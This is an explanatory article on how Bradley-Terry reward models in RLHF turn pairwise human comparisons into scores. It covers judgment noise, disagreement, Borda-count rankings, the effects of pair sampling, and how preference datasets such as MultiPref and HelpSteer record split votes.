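# Representing uncertainty about human preferences in reward models: Bradley-Terry scores and distributional alternatives

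## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores AI responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers need one because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as the right tone in a condolence note, can't be checked by a program the way a sum or a piece of code can. People have to judge it, and they find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgments on the millions of responses that nobody will read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tasks with checkable answers may come to make up more of model training, but preference data remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not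 Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

Most reward models give each response a single number. The judges whose comparisons train these models disagree with each other, sometimes reverse their own judgments a few days later, and never see most of the questions a chatbot will face. Distributional preference models, which output a probability distribution instead, are meant to capture some of this uncertainty. Understanding what they add requires understanding ordinary reward models first.

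### From one choice to one number

A person might compare two responses to a question about the capital of France. Response A names Paris and adds a remark about its history and the Eiffel Tower, and Response B is just "Paris". The person picks A. Developers typically get both responses by sampling twice from the same language model, which they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

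The pair is an example from Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which also shows how much the form of the question varies. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale with no tie, so judges had to favor one response. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena let its judges declare a tie. Almost everyone then discards the grades and keeps only which response the judge chose and which the judge rejected.

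The reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer added at the end. The language model converts the prompt and one response into a long list of numbers, and the linear layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce one score. The same network then scores the other response. We call the two scores r(A) and r(B).

To learn from the judge's choice, the model needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, and Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the reward models built on it as the most common kind. The rule is

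P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the preference probability, the chance that a randomly drawn judge picks A over B for this prompt. Suppose r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.2. The score gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 judges in 100 would pick A. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction because only the gap enters the formula, so a single score has no meaning on its own. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A, so a gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

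Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the judge picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge picked B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap equals, in size, the probability the model gave to the choice the judge did not make. That is 0.27 if the judge picks A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 if the judge picks B, which narrows it, so the less expected choice produces the larger correction. If 100 judges saw this pair and 73 chose A, the widening and narrowing corrections would cancel at a gap of almost exactly 1.

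Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess tournaments in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In a tournament, each player has many games. The same is true of chatbot leaderboards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, which is more than 26,000 matches per model. In reward modeling, the "player" is a single response to a single prompt, and it is usually compared only once. That is too little data to estimate a separate rating for each response, so the network predicts the score from the text. A verdict on one answer about Paris then also shifts the scores of similar answers about Rome. The accuracy of the scores therefore depends on how well the network generalizes from one response to another.

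### What developers do with the scores

The scores have two main uses. One is further training. The language model that developers train or filter with the scores is the policy, and reinforcement learning changes its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process would drag the policy toward text unlike anything the judges saw, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each response y the policy receives

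r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Say β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as before to produce response A. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, the penalty is 0.3, and A's score of 1.2 shrinks to 0.9. Averaged over responses, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for it besides unreliable scores: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

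The same paper contains the exact solution to this trade-off, a policy that gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). A score gap of 1 between A and B therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(1/β). With β at 1, that factor is 2.7, the same as the odds among the judges. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000, so the policy almost never produces B, even though 27 judges in 100 would have preferred it.

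The other use, best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues argue from this kind of use that a reward model need not get the Bradley-Terry probabilities right, as long as it ranks responses correctly. That is true for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as halving β.

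Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry likelihood but replaces the score with β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

### Thurstone's noisy judge

An older model gives one possible explanation for the logistic curve, which can look arbitrary. In his 1927 psychology paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the perceived excellence of a sample fluctuates. Each time someone looks at a sample, the value they perceive is a fresh draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and they prefer the sample with the higher value.

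Give response A a mean μ(A) and a standard deviation s(A), and likewise for B. If the two draws are independent, their difference is normal too, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the form in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a paper on listening tests and similar judgments. With means of 1.2 and 0.2 and both standard deviations at 1, A wins 76% of the time. Raise one standard deviation to 3, because judges can't settle on what they make of that response, and the figure falls to 62% although neither mean has moved. Bradley-Terry has no counterpart to that second dial. Thurstone himself often set it aside, since his simplest case makes all the standard deviations equal to spare the arithmetic.

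Thurstone's model becomes the Bradley-Terry model when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, with the same spread for every response. A Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that A comes out ahead is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, retell a psychological interpretation of the two noise distributions, in which an impression is built from many small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the impression is normally distributed. If it goes by the strongest one, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution for most common distributions of stimuli.

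The choice between Gumbel and normal noise rarely matters much, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. If both kinds of noise have the same spread, a score gap of 1 gives the stronger response a 73% chance of winning under Bradley-Terry and 71% under Thurstone. The relative difference in the weaker response's chances is larger at the extremes. At a gap of 5, it wins about 7 times in 1,000 under Bradley-Terry and 3 times in 1,000 under Thurstone. A good fit also doesn't show that the noise in people's judgments is Gumbel. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that other noise distributions give exactly the same probabilities for comparisons of two items. Only choices among three or more items identify the Gumbel uniquely.

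The noise in preference judgments can come from inconsistency within each judge or from differences between judges. Thurstone had in mind one observer judging repeatedly. He thought his law would extend to a group in which each person judges once, but only "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Sun and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that each judge is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias, so the randomness comes from which judge happens to get the question. A preference probability of 0.73 could therefore mean that each person picks A about 73% of the time, or that 73% of people always pick A and the rest never do.

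### Three kinds of uncertainty

The first sort of wavering is judgment noise, which is variation in the answers one person would give to the same comparison on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found a judge who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. That case is extreme, but the ordinary level of noise is also high. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 cases. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). Because these samples are small, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.

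Averaging several judgments per comparison cancels out random errors, but judges sometimes err in the same direction, and averaging alone does not correct for that. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the judges rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Whether such filtering improves reward models is an open question.

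Persistent disagreement means stable differences between people about which response is better. In the Paris example, someone filling in a crossword will want the one-word answer today and next week, while a child writing a school report will want to read about the Eiffel Tower. Asking a thousand more people would measure the size of each group more precisely but would not remove the disagreement. Averaging does harm here because an even split produces a score gap of zero, the same as for two responses that everyone finds equally good. It is better to give different people different answers, or at least to record that the question divides them. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about judges' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. Models trained on the cleaned labels outperformed those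 trained on conventionally merged ones. However, two judges may differ consistently only because one reads "helpful" as informative and the other as comforting, in which case the instructions need fixing before any personalization.

The third kind, limited-data uncertainty, comes from the model's lack of data rather than from the judges. A restaurant with two five-star reviews may be wonderful, or both reviewers may be friends of the owner, and more reviews would settle it. Researchers also call this epistemic uncertainty. By definition, more labels would remove it, so the right response is to collect them, preferably where the model knows least. There is some evidence that targeting labels this way helps. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a language model predicted how people would split on whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers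 spent a fixed budget of human labels on cases it was unsure about. Choosing cases by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, against 8.2 when they chose by total uncertainty. However, the advantage vanished at small budgets, and a crude rule based on counting existing labels did just as well.

Much of the literature uses only two categories of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from variability in human annotations. The second category combines an annotator who wavers between answers with two groups of annotators who firmly disagree, although it makes sense to average out the wavering but not the disagreement.

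*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that the usual comparison data, in which anonymous judges each make one forced choice, cannot distinguish three explanations for an even split. Every judge may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or all may regard the responses as tied and choose only because the form requires it. The first case calls for denoising, the second for personalizing, and the third for asking again or abstaining. The paper proves that all three produce identical data for any number of labels, so collecting more of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

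## What a Bradley-Terry score keeps and discards

A score gap can record exactly what share of judges prefer one response to another. Suppose ten people compare the two answers about Paris and six pick the longer one. A developer can train on the ten votes one at a time or on a soft label, which is the share of judges who chose a response, used as the training target in place of the majority's choice. The soft label here is 0.6, and the loss is

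−0.6 · log σ(g) − 0.4 · log(1 − σ(g)),

where g is the score gap. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, note that such a loss is smallest when σ(g) equals the soft label. The best gap is therefore log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Ten separate votes lead to the same gap, but a majority label does not, because it turns 6–4 into a unanimous verdict.

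### When no set of scores fits

With three or more responses, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both gaps are 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts that 88% of judges prefer A to C. The real figure may be quite different. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but only nine of the gaps can vary freely, and the other 36 follow by addition.

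In the worst case, preferences run in a circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people. One ranks the responses C, A, B from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them A, B, C. Each person is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. To match these shares, each score gap around the circle would have to be log 2, or 0.69, for a total of 2.08. But the gaps must sum to zero, since each score is added once and subtracted once. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

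A larger network doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues, who analyze the same circle, show that a reward model's error comes from treating different responses as the same and from contradictions in the pooled preferences. A more detailed representation of the text reduces the confusion between responses, but it can expose more contradictions that no single score can resolve.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies a kind of dataset that Bradley-Terry always fits. For each prompt, the chosen response is drawn from one pool and the rejected response is drawn independently from another. The right score for a response is the logarithm of its frequency among the chosen responses divided by its frequency among the rejected ones. If an answer makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, its score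 is log 3, or about 1.1. If the draws are not independent, for example because developers produce each chosen response by editing the rejected one, Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model.

When no scores fit the preferences perfectly, training converges to the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this approximation has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data, so pairs that appear more often count for more. They tested this with artificial preferences that no scores could reproduce. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the scores approached the predicted approximation, but the average error in the preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With preferences that did follow Bradley-Terry, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

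### Evidence, disagreement and unanimity

Even a perfect fit discards information, including how many votes were cast. Votes of 6–4 and 600–400 both produce a gap of 0.41. By the usual approximation, ten such votes are compatible with a true preference probability anywhere from about 30% to 84%, while a thousand votes narrow the range to 57–63%. The thousand votes carry more weight during training, because each adds its own term to the loss, but the trained model outputs 0.41 either way, so its users can't tell the two cases apart. If the developer averages each pair's votes into one soft label without weighting it by the number of votes, the thousand votes carry no extra weight in training either.

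Most pairs in a real dataset have only one vote, so a score is based mainly on votes on similar responses. A reward model trained only on votes about cooking questions will still score an answer about tenancy law, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that it is a guess.

When judges split evenly between two responses, the responses get equal Bradley-Terry scores, whether the judges are indifferent or firmly divided. Two boiled-egg recipes that differ only by a comma can therefore look the same as two essays for and against zoos, even though either recipe is fine and half the readers would object to each essay.

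*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as depending on both the difference in value between the responses and how closely the judge attends to the pair. This adds another ambiguity, because a small gap in scores may mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much better but the judges skimmed them. Attention that varies from pair to pair can also produce circular preferences. The paper shows that Bradley-Terry scores can be wrong even with unlimited data, and that comparisons alone are not enough to separate value from attention.

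If all the judges agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The loss for a unanimous pair is −log σ(g), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. This is true of a 1–0 vote as well as a 3,000–0 vote, so for nearly every pair in an ordinary dataset, a wider gap lowers the loss. In practice, the gaps stay finite because the network has to give similar responses similar scores, and votes on those responses often conflict. Developers also limit the gaps by stopping training early or penalizing large scores.

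*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty to the loss, which may otherwise have no minimum. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where λ sets its strength. When all judges prefer the same one of two responses, λ = 0.1 produces a score gap of about 2.1 and a predicted preference of 89%, while λ = 0.01 produces 3.9 and 98%. The votes are the same in both cases, so the difference in apparent confidence comes entirely from the developer's choice of λ.

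### Ranking by Borda count

The same paper explains what the scores mean in the more general case where judges' choices depend on information the reward model isn't given. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this information hidden context. It may be the judge's identity or income, a passing mood, or the instructions the judge was following. They prove that the scores rank responses by Borda count if the data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give any response any score.

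Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, a response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the available responses. During training, each win raises a response's score and each loss lowers it. These adjustments cancel when the response's predicted wins, summed over all opponents, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response that wins more on average gets a higher score. The penalty on large scores changes the values but not the order.

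A Bradley-Terry model can give the top score to one response even when most users prefer another. In an example from the paper, response A is worth 10 to 60% of users and 0 to the rest. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of users and 1 to the rest, and response C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B wins 65% of its comparisons on average while A wins 60%, and B gets the top score. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 46% of users prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%.

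Borda count also gives judges a reason to vote dishonestly. A judge who prefers B to C but wants A to win can vote for C over B to lower B's average.

### Why comparisons cannot recover average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they prefer to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

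Suppose the information is worth +10 to the 20% of users who could get the grant and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a minor nuisance. Users are better off seeing it, by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20% vote for it, so the score gap is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 then reduces the odds that the chatbot mentions the grant by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The votes and the gap would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student.

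A better training method can't fix this in general, because the comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In the first, response B is better than A by 3 for half the people and worse by 1 for the other half, so B is better on average by 1. In the second, B is better by 1 for half the people and worse by 3 for the other half, so B is worse on average by 1. Half the people prefer B in both populations, so any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one.

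The proof assumes that people always choose what is better for them. Real judges sometimes change their answers, and how often they do so carries some information about how much they care, because someone with a slight preference changes their answer more often than someone with a strong one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if every comparison came from a single set of Bradley-Terry utilities, enough repetitions would recover those utilities, up to a constant.

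Pooling many people's votes discards much of this information. Suppose each student in the grant example follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the benefits as score gaps. The low-income students pick the grant information almost every time, and the others pick it 27% of the time. The pooled share is 41.5%, which gives a score gap of −0.34. This is closer to zero but still has the wrong sign. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that average utility cannot be recovered when each user provides only one comparison, and studies how many repeated comparisons per user would be enough.

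Whether a reward model should maximize average benefit is debatable. Doing so treats ten units of benefit to one student as equal to one unit for each of ten others, and there is no common scale for checking that across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight, which hurts the low-income students here but would help if the intense minority were fanatics. The problem is that developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model adopt Borda count without choosing it.

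### The choice of pairs

The Borda theorem holds when developers sample all pairs equally often. They rarely do, because the responses come from a language model that writes some answers much more often than others. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley-Terry can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution that produced the responses. With those scores, each response's predicted win rate against opponents from that distribution matches its real win rate against them.

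How often each pair is compared can change the ranking of the three responses worth 10, 3 and 2 to most of their users. With equal sampling, B ranked above A. If the language model instead writes A and B 47% of the time each and C only 6% of the time, four-fifths of the informative comparisons are between A and B, and the best-fitting scores become about 1.26 for A, 0.95 for B and 0 for C. A now ranks above B, although the judges' preferences are unchanged. A similar change can happen during ordinary development, because reinforcement learning changes which responses the policy writes. Developers then collect new comparisons between those responses, and the next reward model may rank the old ones differently. Munos and colleagues propose a model that reads both responses at once and predicts the preference probability directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions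 do not depend on how often each pair appears.

The choice of pairs also affects how well scores carry over to new questions. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity, which is low when two scoring rules can agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the responses that matter at test time. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

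| Training data | Typical score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

The two datasets at the bottom consist largely of safety-related comparisons. Models trained on them produced larger gaps than the SHP model but ranked fewer test pairs correctly, so large gaps don't guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar questions. With only four datasets, these results illustrate the theory more than they test it.

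### When scores become probabilities

Turning the scores into probabilities of individual responses or events can introduce a further distortion. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated robot instead of human preferences. A small language model predicted how a robot arm's push on a cube would end, choosing among 12 outcomes such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew how often each outcome occurred. On layouts it had not seen, the model's accident risk estimates were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points.

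Shi and colleagues then trained the model further on truthful comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation produced an outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose the cube ends up on the left 60% of the time, on the right 40% of the time, and never in the middle. The outcome closer to where the cube landed wins each comparison, so "middle" beats "left" whenever the cube lands on the right, and beats "right" whenever it lands on the left. If all pairs are equally common, "middle" wins half its comparisons, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives it about a third of the probability even though it never happens. The fitted probabilities reflect how often an outcome is closer than its rival to what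 happened, not how likely it is.

More data doesn't remove the distortion, because the best fit itself contains it. Shi and colleagues calculated before training that about 38 points would end up on outcomes that never occurred. Training on the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points there. The experiment also shows how much the Borda theorem depends on uniform sampling. The candidate outcomes came mostly from the model's own predictions, and the best-fitting scores ranked outcomes differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

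The loss of utility was modest and depended on the setup. If the robot kept its old risk threshold, it rejected too many safe pushes and lost about 3 points of utility per decision. Resetting the threshold with true outcome data removed the loss. Once the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points were still misplaced, but the average utility loss fell below 1 point. They tested only one model, one task and one judging rule.

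For chatbots, the equivalent mistake would be to read a policy's probabilities as the shares of people who like each response best. When β is 1 and the starting model gives all responses equal probability, the same formula as in the robot experiment converts scores into the policy's probabilities. A bland compromise that is nobody's favorite can then appear often, as the middle position did.

### When the order is enough

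Many uses of a reward model need only the correct ranking of responses, and there is a good case that Bradley-Terry often provides it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average utility if hidden context only adds a random deviation to each response's average utility, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. These assumptions reasonably describe judges who sometimes misread or misclick.

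The assumption that deviations from the average follow the same distribution for both responses describes lasting disagreement poorly. In the grant example, the deviation is +8.8 for low-income students and −2.2 for everyone else, while the competing content has no such split. The distributions therefore differ, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the order comes out wrong.

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their earlier paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) explicitly aim to rank responses correctly. They assume that each response has a true score and that judges are more likely to identify the better response when the difference in scores is larger. Under these assumptions, a model that predicts the judges' verdicts well enough will also put most pairs in the true order.

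If only the order of responses matters, other models could replace Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from one response at a time, whether a judge had chosen it, and used the predicted log-odds as the response's score. They compared these classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models served as the judges, with added noise that made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. For each prompt, they used the trained model to pick the best of 500 responses, then evaluated that response with the simulated judge's noise-free score.

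The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing two responses to the same prompt, especially when those two were of similar quality.

These experiments support the claim that a reward model can select good responses without accurate preference probabilities. They don't address disagreement between people, because all the simulated judges in a run shared one true score. The classifiers also still have the Borda problem, because they estimate a response's overall chance of winning, which is its Borda count when pairs are chosen uniformly at random.

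Ranking responses correctly is also not enough to identify the policy people prefer when a policy has to spread its probability over several responses, as it does under a drift penalty. Munos and colleagues construct a case where Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, with scores of 0 for response A, log 9 for B and log 2 for C, and a constraint requires the policy to write A exactly twice as often as B. A policy that writes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always writes C has an average score of 0.69, yet judges prefer its responses to the first policy's in 50 of 99 comparisons. Training for the highest average score would therefore select the first policy, although people slightly prefer the second.

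## Collecting labels that can reveal uncertainty

A reward model can learn only as much about disagreement as its labels record. Judges can easily explain their votes while they are labeling, but the reasons behind a split vote are very hard to recover later.

### Three numbers behind one vote share

Saravanan and colleagues, who proved that an even split has several indistinguishable explanations, score each reaction a judge has to a pair of responses. The score is +1 if the judge prefers A, −1 if the judge prefers B, and 0 if the judge has no strict preference. A judge who always prefers A has a personal average of 1, and one who prefers A three times in four and B the fourth time has an average of 0.5.

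The average preference, μ, is the mean of these personal averages. Persistent disagreement, τ, is their variance. It is 0 if every judge has the same average, and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B. The remaining number, α, is the share of reactions with no strict preference.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. The paper assumes that a judge without a preference flips a fair coin, so the chance of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α.

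If 73% of the votes are for A, μ is 0.46, but different groups of judges could produce that result. If 73% of judges always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, τ is about 0.79. If every judge picks A 73% of the time, τ is 0. It might also be that 46% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the remaining 54% flip coins, half of which land on A. The exact limits are α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Both α and τ must therefore be 0 when the vote is unanimous, and they can vary most when it is evenly split.

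### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Three extreme cases all produce an even split among anonymous judges, but we can tell them apart if the judges answer twice or can abstain.

| Reason for the even split | τ | α | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, changes answer | Judges abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
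| Lasting split: half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden ties: nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice distinguishes the lasting split from noise and hidden ties. Two votes from different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Votes from the same person disagree less often when there is a lasting split, with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, because a person's stable leaning makes the second answer resemble the first. The two rates differ by τ/2, which is 0.5 for the lasting split and 0 for noise and hidden ties.

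Asking the same judge again can't separate noise from hidden ties, because a judge without a preference picks at random each time. Letting judges abstain can, since the share who do is α. Real pairs will often involve both conflicting preferences and indifference. Suppose 40% of judges always prefer A, 40% always prefer B and 20% don't care. When they must choose, different judges disagree 50% of the time, but the same judge changes answer only 10% of the time. The difference between these rates, 0.4, gives a τ of 0.8. When they can abstain, the abstentions give an α of 0.2.

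Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting most labels through ordinary forced choices and repeating only a smaller subset of the questions. They tested the idea only on synthetic data generated from their own model. Each simulated pair called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalizing, or asking again. The vote shares were the same in all three groups, so a rule that used only the 512 anonymous votes per pair did little better than chance at identifying the right action. When they added up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with an abstain option, the rule identified all three reliably.

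Those are far more votes than real pairs get. With three to five votes per pair, a developer would have to estimate τ for a whole category, such as medical questions, even though τ may vary within it. The simplest estimator also underestimates τ when votes are scarce, by 0.2 on average with five forced choices per pair and no overall preference, although the paper gives a correction.

Real judges may also break the assumptions. A judge who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which inflates the estimate of τ. Judges without a preference may not choose each response equally often. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. The second responses may have come from stronger models more often, or judges may favor whatever they read last. If judges do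 favor the last response, repeating a comparison in the same order will make that habit look like a stable preference, so it makes sense to swap the order.

The abstain option should probably be split into several options. In the theory, α lumps together people who like both responses equally, people who refuse to choose and people who find the two impossible to compare. A developer would want to treat these groups differently, and separate buttons add almost no work.

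Little human data is available for the formula. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who repeated some of their judgments could answer "about the same", which is close to what the theory requires. But the prompts came from each participant's own ChatGPT history. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so the experiment measures how often people disagree with themselves but not how often they disagree with each other.

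### What existing datasets record

Most public datasets cannot be used to measure disagreement on a particular pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used only datasets in which at least two judges evaluated every response. Many others do not meet this requirement, including some with a diverse pool of judges, because each judge rates different responses. Four well-known datasets with several judgments per pair differ considerably in the information they keep.

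| Dataset | Judges | Votes per pair | Can a judge call a tie? | What happens to split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | Yes | Individual votes available |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3–5 | Yes, by giving equal ratings | Original release drops large disagreements |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | People, many of them specialists | 3–5 | No | Release drops large disagreements |
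| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | Any number of simulated users | No | Designers control how often they occur |

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with votes from two crowdworkers and two experts. It also includes judge identifiers, which *RE-PO* (2025) uses to estimate the reliability of each of the 227 judges in the training data. *RE-PO* estimates that most judges are highly reliable and gives less weight to the votes of the rest.

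A low reliability estimate may mean that a judge is careless or has steady but unusual tastes. Identifiers that link each judge's labels help tell these apart without repeated questions. For example, a judge who picks the shorter response in 40 of 45 pairs has a consistent preference and isn't guessing.

Annotator identifiers also matter because pooled votes can follow a different pattern from any one person's votes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model recovers one person's preferences if that person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule. The pooled votes of people with different preferences generally don't follow the rule, even if each person's votes do. With identifiers, a developer can fit preferences separately for each person or group.

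For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response on a five-point scale, and added two more raters when the first three differed by more than two points. Contested responses therefore have more ratings than others. The researchers and their vendor later excluded about half of all annotations, some for poor quality and some for disagreeing too much.

HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons of the same responses, but its filtering discards some of the disagreement between judges. Judges give each pair a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers keep the three scores closest together and drop the pair if these still span more than two points. From −3, −1, 2 and 3, they would keep −1, 2 and 3, then drop the pair because those scores span four points. For the remaining pairs, they average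 the three scores, round to the nearest integer, and leave out pairs that round to zero. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average −0.33, so that pair is left out. This step excludes 22% of the samples.

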